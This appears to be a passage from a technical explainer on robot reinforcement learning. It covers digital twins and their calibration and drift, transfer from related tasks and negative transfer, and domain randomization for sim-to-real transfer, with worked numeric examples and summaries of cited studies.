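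*Reinforcement Twinning* (Schena, Marques and colleagues, 2023) fits the twin and trains the policy in one loop. It fits the twin with a form of *data assimilation*, the family of methods weather forecasters use to correct a running model with new measurements. It trains two policies side by side. A *model-free* policy learns by trial and error from the rewards on the real system, and a *model-based* policy learns by practicing in the twin.

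After each real episode, the computer updates the model-free policy from the recorded rewards. It then replays the recorded commands in the twin and adjusts the twin's parameters to reduce the mismatch with the real trajectory. It calculates these adjustments with the *adjoint method*, which solves a related set of equations backward in time to get the effect of every parameter in one pass. The computer then uses the same method to improve the model-based policy inside the corrected twin. It runs both policies in the twin and chooses the better one to control the real system in the next episode. If the other policy stops improving, the computer copies the better one's settings to it.

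Schena and colleagues tested the method on three simulated systems, with 20 episodes for each: a 5-megawatt wind turbine in gusty wind, a 3-gram flapping-wing drone that had to fly 5 m up and 5 m across against a headwind, and a tank of liquid hydrogen that had to stay near a set pressure as the heat reaching it varied. In the paper's table of results, the twin's squared error fell by a factor of about 5 for the turbine, 30 for the drone and 3,000 for the tank, though the text gives rounder factors of 10, 100 and 10,000. The model-based policy cut the control cost, a measure of how far the system strays from its target, by 92% for the turbine, 58% for the drone and 55% for the tank. The model-free policy cut it by more for the drone and by slightly less for the other two.

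These are good results for 20 episodes, but two of the tests were fairly easy. The drone and tank twins used the same equations as the "real" systems, so the method only had to find three parameters for each. The turbine twin used a 12-parameter formula to approximate a performance map from a different calculation. It improved the least and kept underestimating the generator's speed by about 1 radian per second. Schena and colleagues leave open whether the formula or a shortage of data caused this.

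Because the two policies compete inside the twin, the wrong policy can win if the twin is inaccurate. Poletti, Schena and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Twinning for Hybrid Control of Flapping-Wing Drones*, therefore added a check on how well the twin agrees with the real system, and the model-free policy takes control when agreement is poor. They tested this on a simulated drone, with 25 training runs of 250 episodes. With a twin already calibrated on 20 recorded flights, the combined method learned faster than trial and error alone and ended with a higher reward. When the twin started from random values, a policy trained only inside it did worst, and the combined method pulled ahead of trial and error alone after about 30 episodes.

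Mendez and colleagues replaced the two competing policies with a single search. The twin predicts the reward of each candidate policy, and a statistical model learns from real episodes how much to correct that prediction. The rewards below are averages over eight wind conditions.

| Policy | Real episodes used to search for it | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Constant maximum command | 0 | 39.1 |
| Best policy found in the twin | 0 | 93.7 |
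| Search without the twin | 500 | 97.9 |
| Search without the twin, more candidates per step | 500 | 99.6 |
| Search confined to policies near the twin's favorite | 500 | 95.8 |
| Search that starts there but can expand | 500 | 102.3 |

The twin lacked an important piece of physics and its reward predictions were very inaccurate, but it still produced a policy that earned more than twice the reward of the constant command. This comparison somewhat overstates the twin's benefit, because calibration took 52 real episodes and the constant command was a poor one. The confined search did worse than the searches without a twin. The inaccurate twin was therefore a good starting point for the search, as long as measured rewards could take precedence over its predictions.

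### Ordinary data and rare failures

A system that runs well produces plenty of data about normal operation but little about dangerous conditions, because operators avoid overloads and collisions. When dangerous episodes do occur, automatic cut-offs end most of them before they produce much useful data.

Mendez and colleagues' experiment shows that ordinary data can reveal little about a twin's parameters. Under a constant command, four of the twin's six parameters had no effect on any measurement, so the values the fitting program returned for them were largely arbitrary. Among fits that were nearly equally good, one parameter ranged from 4.80 to 7.05, while the predicted flow changed by at most 3%. Recording more episodes under the same command would not have helped. When the researchers then applied an oscillating command, the twin calibrated on the constant command had almost five times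 the error of a twin calibrated on oscillating commands, although the two were about equally accurate on the constant command.

A digital twin's score on routine data is a poor guide to its accuracy in unusual conditions. A physics engine remains partly reliable, because momentum and gravity work the same way in a crash. But a crash also depends on when a grip starts to slip, how a bent part behaves and what breaks first, and none of these can be learned from normal operation. A world model trained only on recordings lacks even the built-in physics, so if every recorded grasp succeeded, it may well predict success for a bad grasp too.

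Yang and colleagues included failed attempts in their training data, and this seems to have mattered a lot. When they removed the part of the scoring network's training that uses failures, success at sorting bricks fell from 70% to 35%. Dropping a brick is harmless, but nobody can record a few hundred cases of an arm hitting a person, or of a turbine spinning itself apart, to complete a data set. Testing spare parts to destruction can fill some of the gap, though a gripper that fails on a test bench won't necessarily fail the same way on the arm.

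### Experiments that teach the twin more

If ordinary operation provides too little information about the twin's parameters, the engineer can choose commands that provide more. The standard measure is *Fisher information*, which is how strongly the expected sensor readings would change if a parameter changed slightly, relative to the sensor noise. If an experiment gives zero information about a parameter, its data can't be used to estimate that parameter. Mendez and colleagues scored 16 oscillating commands by how much information each gave about the combination of parameters that was hardest to estimate, then ran the best one. The constant command scored zero, and the first command they selected scored 231.

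After 52 episodes, the estimates of two of the four invisible parameters were close to their true values, at 0.399 against 0.40 and 0.111 against 0.10. The other two were still far off. One had reached the upper limit of its permitted range, apparently because it was now helping to compensate for the missing interaction between devices. The experiment made more of the twin's parameters measurable but didn't supply the missing physics, because the method only calculates information about parameters the twin already has. For the sliding block, it would identify better ways to measure μ, but not ways to look for a wet patch.

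Informative experiments are often dangerous. The patch is detectable only when the block moves at 3 m/s, and the block then travels more than twice as far as the twin predicted, perhaps off the end of the table. Finding out when a gripper slips requires letting it nearly slip. Poletti and colleagues describe the same dilemma for their drone: random commands may cause damaging flights, while overly restricted ones may teach the twin too little. Mendez and colleagues were lucky that their chosen command raised the reward from 39 to 66. A cautious engineer would increase the speed in small steps and compare prediction with measurement after each one. This works when friction changes gradually, but at the edge of a wet patch it changes suddenly, and the last safe step gives no warning of the change.

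### Drift

Even a well-calibrated twin goes out of date. Gears wear, ice builds up on turbine blades, or someone fits a heavier gripper. Such gradual or sudden change in the real system is called *drift*, and the usual way to detect it is to keep comparing the twin's predictions with sensor readings.

Suppose the twin's error in one joint angle normally scatters around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees, and wear then shifts it by 0.05 degrees. Any single error still looks normal. But the average of 100 independent errors has a standard error of only 0.01 degrees, so the shift stands out clearly. (Successive errors on a real machine tend to resemble one another, so a monitor needs more readings than this.)

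The twin's error can grow because the machine has changed or because the policy has changed and moved into states where the twin was never accurate. Poletti and colleagues saw the second case during training. After the twin became reliable, the policy improved and reached new flight conditions, and the twin became unreliable again. One way to tell the two causes apart is to repeat a fixed test motion at regular intervals. If the error on that motion grows, the machine has probably changed.

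The safety margin gives a threshold for recalibrating the twin. An engineer sets the margin for a particular error per step, so it is no longer valid once the measured error exceeds that figure. This may happen long before the twin's predictions look bad to a person.

A twin's accuracy also depends on which data are used to recalibrate it. Schena and colleagues used only the latest episode, which lets a twin adapt quickly but does nothing to keep it accurate in conditions that haven't occurred recently. Poletti and colleagues compared two rules for choosing which flights to keep. As training went on, the twin disagreed with the real system less often when they kept the most varied flights, and more often when they kept the flights that stayed closest to the target. The flights closest to the target resemble one another, so they have the same problem as ordinary data.

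A policy trained in an outdated twin learns to control a machine that differs from the real one. In one of Poletti and colleagues' tests, the drone was a third heavier than the one used to calibrate the twin. Lift equal to the old weight supports only three-quarters of the new weight, so a drone that applied it would start to fall at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity. The policy would correct some of this because it responds to lost height, but each correction would start late.

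In that test, and in another with a 3 mm shift in the point where the air pushes on the wings, the agreement check at first gave the model-free policy most of the control. As new flights corrected the twin, the model-based policy took over more often and the reward rose quickly. The drone learned to climb to its target and hover there, with a slight overshoot when it was heavier. But the model-free policy was also untrained at the start and had to learn by making mistakes in flight. An operator who can't accept those mistakes needs a safe fallback policy ready before the drift begins.

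After the twin is recalibrated, the policy still needs more training and testing in the corrected version. More frequent updating isn't always better. Mendez and colleagues' system didn't drift, and their search ended with a reward of 102.3 when they didn't update the twin and 101.6 when they kept updating it.

### Whether simulators repay their cost

Roboticists disagree about whether this work is worth it. Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, has "a high degree of confidence" that the winning approach will build traditional simulators from real scenes, train in them and return to the real world. Vedder draws a comparison with language models, which first learned by imitating text and then became much more reliable through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Robots that learn by imitation have similar reliability problems, and Vedder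 considers it untenable for people to correct them by hand on every new task.

The comparison is imperfect, however, because a robot that practices on simulated cables faces a sim-to-real gap. A language model that practices on math faces nothing like it, since a math problem has the same answer in training as in use. Vedder makes a good case that robots need a lot of practice, but doesn't show that a simulator can be accurate enough to provide it.

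World Labs offers more direct evidence. It trained policies entirely in simulation and ran them on real robots for an hour without human help, on five tasks that included plugging in cables and moving test tubes. This is impressive because critics expect simulators to get objects such as cables wrong. But World Labs has a product to sell, and it doesn't report how many such hours it attempted. Its phrase "zero real-world training data" applies only to training the policy, and building the simulator took real measurements and demonstrations.

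Jang's *Robots Must Be Ephemeralized* (2021) lists some of the older practical arguments: repeatable experiments, fewer worries about safety during learning, and no need to maintain thousands of robots that wear out at different rates.

Researchers who prefer to train directly in the real world argue that a simulator shifts the labor to building the simulation. Soft toys and hinged tools are very hard to simulate, and someone who scans them still has to arrange a believable room around them. A real robot can practice with any household object at hand, with no programming. The team also can't tell whether the simulator helped until it runs the policy on a real robot, so it may as well train there and avoid the gap between simulation and reality. Robots that learn quickly, such as the Open Ant, have made this position more attractive.

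The blog post *learned sims* takes a position in between. It agrees that the best robotics companies will have the best simulators, but expects hand-built ones to run into the same limits as computer vision did before deep learning, so simulators would have to be learned from data. The success of RISE with clothes and a moving conveyor belt supports this view, while the failures in Singh's audit count against it. Learning a simulator still takes a lot of computation. Yang and colleagues trained their image-predicting network for about a week on 16 high-end processors, then needed about four more days on eight processors to adapt the world model to a particular task.

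Reuse could make a digital twin more worthwhile. World Labs argues that a task reconstructed once can serve many policies and several kinds of robot, which spreads out the work of building it. A team that needs one policy for one cheap, sturdy arm may still do better to let the arm practice, provided that failures do little damage, as with bricks and backpacks. For a tank of liquid hydrogen, practice has to start in a simulator, even though the recordings available to build that simulator will contain hardly any failures.

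## Choosing what to carry over from related tasks

A team teaching the widget arm a new job rarely starts with nothing. Besides a digital twin, it may have the policy for last year's widget, recordings from similar arms, or a large policy that another company trained on hundreds of tasks. But some of what was true in those other tasks will be false for the new widget.

### What a learner can reuse

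The simplest option is *fine-tuning*, in which the team copies the old policy's *weights*, the numbers inside its neural network, and continues training on the new task. If the new widget is slightly wider than the old one, the copied policy already reaches for it correctly, and only the grip has to change.

Many algorithms also train a *value function*, a second network that estimates how much reward will follow from a state or an action. Training uses these estimates to determine whether an action turned out better than expected. If the team copies the policy but starts the value function from random numbers, the early estimates are mostly noise, and training on them can ruin a good policy. In *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), pretraining both networks raised sample efficiency by 30.9% on average compared with pretraining the policy alone, although it gave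 no extra gain in three of the 15 test environments.

Recorded experience is harder to reuse than it looks. Each record holds a state, an action, a reward and the next state, and the usual way to estimate an action's value is

reward + γ × (value of the best action in the next state)

The next states in old recordings follow the old system's probabilities. Suppose that after a certain command, last year's gripper kept hold of the part 90% of the time, while the new gripper keeps hold of it 60% of the time. If holding the part is worth 10 and dropping it is worth 0, the future value estimated from the old recordings is 9, but the correct value for the new gripper is 6. Chai, Chen and Fan (2025) show in *Deep Transfer Q-Learning for Offline Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* that simply pooling old and new recordings biases the estimates for this reason.

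Their remedy multiplies each recorded future value by the outcome's probability on the new system divided by its probability on the old one. Here the weights are 0.6/0.9 = 0.67 for a hold and 0.4/0.1 = 4 for a drop, and the average becomes 0.9 × 0.67 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 × 0 = 6. The method also takes the value of the next state from the new task's value function. However, the team has to estimate these ratios from scarce data on the new system, and the rarest event gets the largest weight. If the old gripper never dropped anything, the recordings contain no drops, and weighting cannot add them.

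A *representation* is the compressed description that a network's early layers compute from raw input, such as the positions of objects in a camera image. A team can keep those layers and retrain the rest, but how well this works depends on what the layers learned to predict. *FlowScope* (2026) trained surgical robot policies to pick up a needle, using half of the available demonstrations. The success rate was 52% after pretraining on how points in the scene move in three dimensions, 26% after pretraining on the robot's own motion, and 28% with no pretraining. A policy trained on all the demonstrations without pretraining reached 54%.

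If only the reward changes, *successor features* can make old policies useful immediately. Suppose one old policy is predicted to deliver five parts and use 20 units of energy, while another is predicted to deliver three parts and use five units. These predicted totals, learned for every state and action, are the successor features. If each part earns 10 points and each unit of energy loses 1, the policies' values are 30 and 25. If the energy penalty doubles, the values become 10 and 20, so the second policy is now better, and neither has to be run again to find this out. As Guo (2026) notes in *Bayesian transfer for offline Q-learning with multi-task Gaussian processes*, this approach relies on tasks having the same transition dynamics, so it wouldn't work after the change of gripper.

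A *skill* is a short policy for one piece of work, such as closing the gripper on a handle, that can be reused in many tasks. In *Sharing Corrections across Tasks*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) study a very small kind of skill. They leave a pretrained robot policy unchanged and train a second network, an *editor*, to adjust the movements the policy proposes. They hypothesize that the same corrections recur across tasks wherever a gripper touches an object or has to line up with it.

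Finally, a team can transfer the goal itself. In an example from Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, people demonstrate driving on a closed track, but the car has to drive on city streets. *Inverse reinforcement learning* works backward from the demonstrations to a reward that would explain them, and ordinary reinforcement learning then maximizes that reward in the city. Many different rewards explain the same driving, so someone has to pick one by convention, and any error in the estimated reward carries over to the new policy. Hao and colleagues show that estimating the reward and the new value function together removes the part of this error that grows in direct proportion to the mistakes on the track side. (A learner can also carry over a way of exploring, or knowledge of which states are dangerous.)

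### Three measures of benefit

Suppose the widget arm's success rate starts at 0% when it learns from scratch, reaches 80% after 500 real attempts and levels off at 90%. With last year's policy, the rate starts at 40%, reaches 80% after 200 attempts and levels off at 85%. Transfer has given the arm a better start and faster learning, but a worse final result.

Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on the job. A better start usually matters most when failures are dangerous, because the earliest policies do much of the harm. But if the arm will assemble a million widgets after training, a final failure rate five percentage points higher means 50,000 extra failures.

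The measures can also disagree in practice. *Learning Robot Behavior Priors from Non-Robotic Synthetic Data* (2026) compared a policy pretrained on synthetic data with one trained from scratch. The pretrained policy did better when both had little robot data. But on some datasets the policy trained from scratch overtook it after only 1,000 to 5,000 samples, contrary to what the researchers had expected. Transfer would have looked like a clear success if the experiment had stopped at 500 samples, so the whole learning curve is worth looking for.

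None of these measures includes the effort of learning the source tasks. A team that already has the old policy needs no extra effort, but if it has to train on source tasks first, reuse must save at least as much effort as that training takes, just as a twin must save at least the effort of building it.

### Negative transfer and the choice of sources

Suppose the widget arm can pick up a part with grip A or grip B, and a huge number of recordings from last year's widget show that A succeeds 80% of the time and B 60%. A learner that trusts the recordings uses A from the start. A learner that starts from scratch needs about 40 tries of each grip to be fairly sure which is better. If the new widget behaves like last year's, those 40 tries of B produce about eight fewer successes than 40 tries of A would have, and the learner that trusts the recordings avoids that loss.

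Now suppose the new widget has a flat side, and B succeeds 90% of the time while A still succeeds 80%. Over 1,000 widgets, the learner that sticks with A misses about 100 successes. The learner that starts afresh needs about 100 tries of each grip to notice the difference, so it misses only about 10. When earlier data makes a learner do worse than starting afresh, it is called negative transfer. It happens here because the recordings, though accurate and plentiful, described a different widget.

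One defense is to check each source against whatever real data the team has. Guo's method scores sets of source tasks by how well a model that includes them predicts the target data, and it can also select no sources. In simulations, it estimated action values more accurately and had less negative transfer than a learner that pooled every source. On data from human decision-making, it achieved a higher expected payoff than using the target data alone or adding the same number of randomly chosen sources.

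The method also compares which states and actions appear in each dataset, but Guo warns against relying on that comparison alone. Two arms can respond differently to the same commands in the same positions. The harder problem is that prediction scores are noisy when target data are scarce. The selection should therefore be most reliable when the team has plenty of target data and needs transfer least.

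A team with too little target data to choose between source tasks can train on many of them instead. Huang and colleagues trained editors on different numbers of simulated tasks and tested each editor on the same 18 other tasks. They sorted the test episodes by whether the editor turned a failure by the original policy into a success, or a success into a failure.

| Source tasks | Episodes rescued | Episodes spoiled | Net change in success |
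|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5% | 22.8% | −22.3 points |
| 16 | 15.8% | 16.5% | −0.7 points |
| 112 | 36.8% | 10.2% | +26.7 points |

The original policy succeeded in 23.3% of episodes, so the editor trained on two tasks turned nearly all of those successes into failures. It succeeded 93.5% of the time on the two tasks it was trained on, so the problem would not have been visible during training. When Huang and colleagues compared six ways of training an editor on 16 tasks, the methods ranked differently on those tasks than on the other 18, so high scores on the source tasks didn't identify the best method either.

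The table shows the weakest of the three methods trained on 112 tasks. The best one raised success to 57.6%. These gains are partly an artifact of the experiment, which made the original policy take a new observation after every five actions, although it was designed to carry out eight at a time. Run as designed, the original policy succeeded 41.2% of the time, and the editors' advantage shrank to between 7 and 17 points. That's still a real improvement, and the contrast between narrow and broad sources doesn't depend on it.

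Even broad sources did some harm, mostly on tasks that the original policy already did well. Success at placing a wine bottle on a cabinet fell from 55% to 22–24% with two of the three methods. Halving every correction reduced the harm and raised overall success by 3 to 9 points, depending on the method. So it may be worth testing weaker corrections before discarding the transferred knowledge.

### Large pretrained robot policies

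The broadest sources available today are policies trained on hundreds of tasks and then fine-tuned for one. Most learn by imitating demonstrations, so they reduce the number of demonstrations needed for a new task rather than the number of risky trials. Reinforcement learning can start from such a policy, as *EXPO-FT* (2026) does on real robots.

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Toyota Research Institute LBM Team, 2025) is the most careful test of the savings. It compared policies pretrained on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, which included more than 500 of the team's own tasks, with policies trained from scratch on a single task. The comparison included 1,800 trials on real robots, and the people running them didn't know which policy they were testing.

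On five complex simulated tasks absent from the pretraining data, the pretrained policies needed less than 30% of the demonstrations to match policies trained from scratch. On the real-world task of setting a breakfast table, a pretrained policy with 15% of the demonstrations beat a from-scratch policy that had all of them. The second result is less impressive than it sounds, because the from-scratch policy never completed the task.

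Pretraining helped more when conditions changed. On 16 simulated tasks that did appear in the pretraining data, the fine-tuned policies were clearly better on three under normal conditions and on ten under altered ones. But in each setting they were clearly worse on one task. At turning a cup upside down, the fine-tuned policy succeeded only 33.5% of the time, and in 89 of 200 attempts the robot never left its starting pose. An average over many tasks can hide a failure like this, so a team that needs one particular task has to test it.

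The benefit of transfer shrinks as data on the new task accumulate. In *Hi3R-VLA* (2026), pretraining on a large collection of real robot recordings raised success by 18.6 points with five demonstrations of the new task and by 6.5 points with 50. In *Sample Complexity of Transfer Learning*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in image classification.

Transferring from a large source can also hurt performance. *Measuring Language Transfer in Robot Policies* (2026) trained robot policies to follow instructions in English and Greek, and starting from a video generation model made them worse in both languages. Other researchers have reported that video pretraining helps. Nobody seems able to predict yet which kinds of pretraining will suit which robots, so teams have to test them.

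### How much mismatch source data can have

Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Algorithmic Framework for Hybrid Reinforcement Learning in Tabular MDPs*, work out how much source data can help when the source and the real system respond differently to the same actions. They assume that both have the same states, actions and rewards. Their method produces a policy whose expected total reward falls short of the best possible by at most the following amount, ignoring constant factors and logarithms:

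H · min{ √(SA/K), Hν + √(S/(N/C + K/A)) }

The symbols mean:

- H is the horizon and, as in the simulation lemma, also the most reward a policy can lose.
- S is the number of states, and A is the number of actions.
- K is the number of episodes on the real system, and N is the number of recorded source episodes.
- ν is the mismatch. For one state and action, add up the absolute differences between the source and real probabilities of every possible next state. ν is an upper limit on this sum for all states and actions. (The sum is twice the total variation distance used in the simulation lemma.)
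- C measures how poorly the recordings cover the situations that matter. For each state, action and step, divide how often the best real policy gets there by how often the source recordings do. C is the largest of these ratios.

C is 1 if the recordings come from the best policy on an identical system. If some crucial situation is 50 times rarer in the recordings than under the best policy, C is at least 50, and 500,000 recorded episodes are no more useful than 10,000 episodes from the best policy on an identical system.

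The formula takes the smaller of two errors. One, √(SA/K), comes from using real data alone, and it keeps shrinking as real episodes accumulate. The other comes from pooling real and source data. Its square-root term shrinks with more data of either kind, but its Hν term does not.

The method makes two deliberately low estimates of each action's value. One uses only real data, and the other uses the pooled data and subtracts an allowance for the mismatch. It then keeps the higher estimate, which is still safely low but closer to the true value.

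For H = 10, S = 100, A = 4 and N/C = 10,000, the table gives the two errors before they are multiplied by H.

| Real episodes K | Mismatch ν | Real data alone | Real and source data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 40,000 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 400 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| 40,000 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.07 |

With 400 real episodes and a mismatch of 0.01, using real data alone gives an error of 1.00. This allows a loss of up to 10 out of 10, so it guarantees nothing. Adding source data cuts the possible loss to about 2, which would take about 10,000 episodes to match with real data alone. The 400 real episodes contribute almost nothing here, since the error would still be 0.20 without them.

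The advantage disappears at about 11,000 real episodes. Collecting more source data could postpone this to 40,000 episodes at most. Even unlimited source data would leave Hν = 0.1, a loss of 1 out of 10, which real data alone reach by that point. At a mismatch of 0.1, Hν is 1, so source data can't improve the guarantee at either number of episodes.

After multiplying by the H in front, the part that never shrinks is H²ν. It has the same squared horizon as the simulation lemma, as one would expect, since recordings from a slightly different system amount to a slightly wrong simulator. Wu and colleagues also prove a nearly matching lower bound for the hardest cases when C is at least A, so no algorithm can remove this term in general.

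The formula is more useful for comparing options than for predicting a robot's score. It leaves out constants, and it counts states one by one, which is impractical for camera images. Wu and colleagues tested the method in a grid world with 16 states, where a move went in the intended direction 95% of the time, compared with as little as 15% in the source data. As the mismatch grew, methods that always relied on the source data rapidly got worse, while theirs stayed stable and did better than learning from real data alone.

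### When nobody knows the mismatch

Wu and colleagues' method needs a value for ν before it starts. In *Leveraging (Biased) Information*, Cheung and Lyu (2024) prove that no method can guarantee an improvement without this kind of knowledge. Their proof concerns repeated choices between options, such as the two grips.

The recordings are identical in both versions of the grip example, so the learner can find out which version the arm is in only by trying grip B on the new widget. But a learner that trusts the recordings does better because it skips those tries. Trying B 40 times to be safe would lose the eight successes that trusting the recordings was supposed to save, yet without those tries the learner may never notice that B has become the better grip.

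The standard method ignores the recordings. Cheung and Lyu show that if a learner has only the recordings and its own trials to go on, and clearly beats the standard method when the recordings are right, it does worse than that method in some case where they are wrong. This holds even with unlimited recordings. *Best Arm Identification with Possibly Biased Offline Data* (2025) proves a similar result for a learner that only has to name the best option at the end.

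Qu, Shi and colleagues (2024) extend this negative result to whole episodes in *Hybrid Transfer Reinforcement Learning*. With a horizon of 10 and a permitted loss of 0.02, a total variation distance of about 0.01 between the source and target dynamics is enough for the worst case to need as many real samples as learning from scratch, up to a constant factor. The source data may still supply a good first policy, but they can't reliably reduce the number of real samples needed to refine it to that accuracy.

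Some kinds of prior knowledge restore the benefit of transfer. Qu and colleagues consider systems in which each state and action either behaves exactly as before or differs by at least a known amount. A learner can then find the changed parts and relearn only those. This might suit a machine with one replaced component, but Wu and colleagues object that real differences are often continuous, as with gradual wear.

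In *Provably Sample-Efficient RL with Side Information about Latent Dynamics*, Liu, Misra and colleagues (2022) give a robot a floor plan. They assume that each movement goes as the plan predicts with at least a known probability above one half. The number of real episodes the robot needs then doesn't depend on the number of locations in the building. In return, they aim only to nearly match the policy that does best under the worst deviations the assumption allows.

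Wu and colleagues describe a version of their method that tries many guesses of the mismatch during learning and favors those that work. In the worst case, its upper bound on the reward lost during learning is H√(SA) times larger than the bound for ignoring the source data, or 200 times larger in the example above.

If a team knows nothing about the mismatch, Cheung and Lyu advise it to ignore the source data. That's sensible when real attempts are easy to make and the team wants a guarantee, but not when learning from scratch would destroy the system. The theorem shows that a team that uses the source data anyway is relying on the tasks being similar, and that more source data won't remove that risk. It doesn't show that transfer usually fails, and the experiments with pretrained robots suggest that it often helps.

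Source data are most likely to help when real data are scarcest. In Wu and colleagues' formula, they help only if ν is below √(SA/K)/H. In the example, that limit is 0.1 with 400 real episodes and 0.01 with 40,000. A team can therefore rely more on the source at first and give it less weight as real episodes come in. Where failures do little harm, it can also train a second learner from scratch, because otherwise it has no way to notice negative transfer.

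Engineers also often know something about how the tasks differ. If the only change to the widget arm is a new gripper, the old recordings of the arm moving through empty air should still be accurate, and only those that involve contact are suspect. Wu and colleagues' method accepts a separate limit on the mismatch for each state and action, so a team could set it near zero for free movement and high for anything that touches a part. If a limit is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, so it makes sense to set high limits wherever a mistake could do damage.

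## Training in simulation so that the policy tolerates its errors

A team that doesn't know exactly how its simulator differs from the real system can train the policy in many different simulators, in the hope that a policy that copes with all of them will also cope with reality. This method, *domain randomization*, is the usual preparation for *zero-shot transfer*, which means running a simulator-trained policy on the real system with no further learning. It works as follows:

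1. Build a simulator and calibrate it as well as possible.
2. List the settings that remain uncertain, such as friction, masses, motor strength or lighting, and give each one a range.
3. At the start of every episode, draw a random value for each setting. The policy doesn't get to see these values.
4. Run the episode, and adjust the policy to raise its average reward over all the simulators drawn so far.

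*Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) traces the idea to work from 1995 that added random noise to a simulated robot's sensors and motors. Recent methods instead vary the simulator's own settings. The idea became popular after 2017, when a network trained only on synthetic images with random textures, lighting and camera positions located real objects to within about 1.5 cm, according to *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026). Around the same time, Sadeghi and Levine flew a real quadrotor with a policy trained only on randomized computer graphics.

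Varying some simulator settings helps much more than varying others. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) varied the background, lighting, stray objects, table height and camera position for robots that act on camera images. Policies trained without any variation did badly in the real world. Varying the camera position and table height helped more than varying the other three, but varying all five worked best.

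### Ranges that are too narrow or too wide

Suppose the widget arm has to push blocks as fast as it can along a table 1 m long, with a heavy penalty if a block falls off. The team randomizes the friction coefficient within the calibrated range of 0.39 to 0.41. The fastest push that keeps the block on the table in every simulator is about 2.8 m/s. But the real table has the wet patch from the earlier example, with a coefficient of 0.10 from 0.6 m onward, so the block slides off the end at about 1.5 m/s.

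If the team widens the range to between 0.10 and 0.70, the fastest safe push drops to 1.4 m/s. On the real table the block then stops after 25 cm, well short of the patch. Nothing falls off, but the arm pushes at half the speed because it has to allow for a table that is slippery everywhere.

*ZEST* (2026), a system for athletic robot movements, adds sensor noise and random pushes, varies the friction and changes the robot's masses slightly. These variations are modest because larger ones made the policies overly conservative or, in some cases, overly aggressive. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) states that very broad ranges can include situations that no policy could solve, which makes training noisier and the result worse.

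Some methods set the ranges automatically. OpenAI widened them as the policy improved, and the resulting policy manipulated a Rubik's Cube with a real robot hand. SimOpt adjusts the ranges until simulated runs match real ones, which requires real data but no real-world reward. Neither method can vary a setting that the simulator doesn't have.

### Policies that work out which simulator they are in

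A single fixed response often can't suit every simulator. For example, two kinds of part may look identical, though one is oily and the other fragile. A hard squeeze earns 10 points with the oily part and nothing with the fragile one, and a gentle squeeze does the reverse. A policy that sees only the current camera image can't tell them apart. If it squeezes hard half the time, it loses 5 points on average with each kind, and any other proportion loses more with one of them. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (Han and Feng, 2026) proves that such a policy loses at least half the difference in reward between the two actions in one of the environments, and that more training data don't help.

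A policy with memory can do better by lifting the part slightly, checking whether it slips, and then choosing how hard to squeeze. Such a policy is usually a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier steps. Engineers don't have to program the test lift, because training rewards any early action that reveals useful information.

The main theoretical result on this comes from Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*. They assume a set of M simulators, one of which matches the real system exactly. Training finds the policy with memory that has the highest average reward over the set. On the real system, that policy falls short of the best possible total reward by at most a constant times

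D × √(M³ H log(MH))

Here H is the horizon, and D is the average number of steps the best route takes between the two states that are hardest to connect.

The proof starts with a different policy, which learns about the system as it acts and loses at most C in any of the M simulators. The policy from domain randomization has the highest average reward, so its average loss is also at most C. In the worst case, all of its loss occurs in the one simulator that matches reality, so the real loss is M times the average, or at most MC. With ten simulators and C = 20, the bound is 200.

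Under this formula, a task 100 times as long has only a little over ten times the loss, so the loss per step shrinks as the task gets longer. A policy without memory can't achieve this in general, because it keeps making the same mistake at every step. If the simulators are clearly distinguishable, the loss grows even more slowly, roughly with the cube of log H. Chen and colleagues prove that if they aren't, no policy can avoid a loss of order √(DMH) in the hardest cases.

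As a guarantee for a particular robot, the formula is nearly useless. With ten simulators and D = 10, and leaving aside the unstated constant, it allows a loss of about 1.3 million over a million steps, more than the largest possible reward. Its conditions are also demanding:

- The real system has to be in the set, so the wet patch would have to be in one of the simulators.
- The system must be able to get from any state to any other. If the arm can drop a part and never pick it up again, a mistake made while identifying the system may be permanent, and the loss can grow in proportion to H.
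- If the settings vary continuously, training must have a reasonable chance of drawing a simulator close to the real one, because the main term of the bound is divided by that chance. Suppose ten independent settings each have to fall in the correct tenth of their range. The chance is then one in ten billion.

The last condition is a good reason not to randomize everything. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) studies a way to address this by using recordings from the real system, before training begins, to focus the randomization on plausible simulator settings.

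### Training for the worst case

The alternative to averaging is *robust training*, which chooses the policy with the highest return in its worst simulator. Suppose a fast policy has a return of 100 in nine simulators and 20 in the tenth, while a careful one has a return of 80 in all ten. Domain randomization chooses the fast policy because its average is higher, 92 against 80, but robust training chooses the careful one because its lowest return is 80 rather than 20.

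Hu and colleagues analyze a version that measures each policy against the best achievable in the same simulator:

π_robust = the π that minimizes the largest value, over all simulators E, of [loss of π in E − smallest possible loss in E]

Because of the subtraction, a simulator in which every policy does badly doesn't dominate the choice. Hu and colleagues point out that Chen and colleagues' result for continuous settings needs random draws close to the real system, and such draws are rare in practice. The robust guarantee doesn't depend on how often a random draw would land near the real system, as long as the set includes that system.

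However, the robust version is much harder to compute. Averaging only requires running the policy in randomly drawn simulators. Robust training has to search for the worst simulator, and the search has to continue throughout training because each improvement to the policy can make a different simulator the worst. A cost limit complicates this, because the simulator with the lowest reward may not be the one with the highest cost. For example, high friction might make a car too slow to reach its goal, while low friction makes it slide into an obstacle. As and colleagues add that these methods usually require teams to change their existing training software substantially, which helps explain why domain randomization is far more common.

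### How a safe average becomes an unsafe policy

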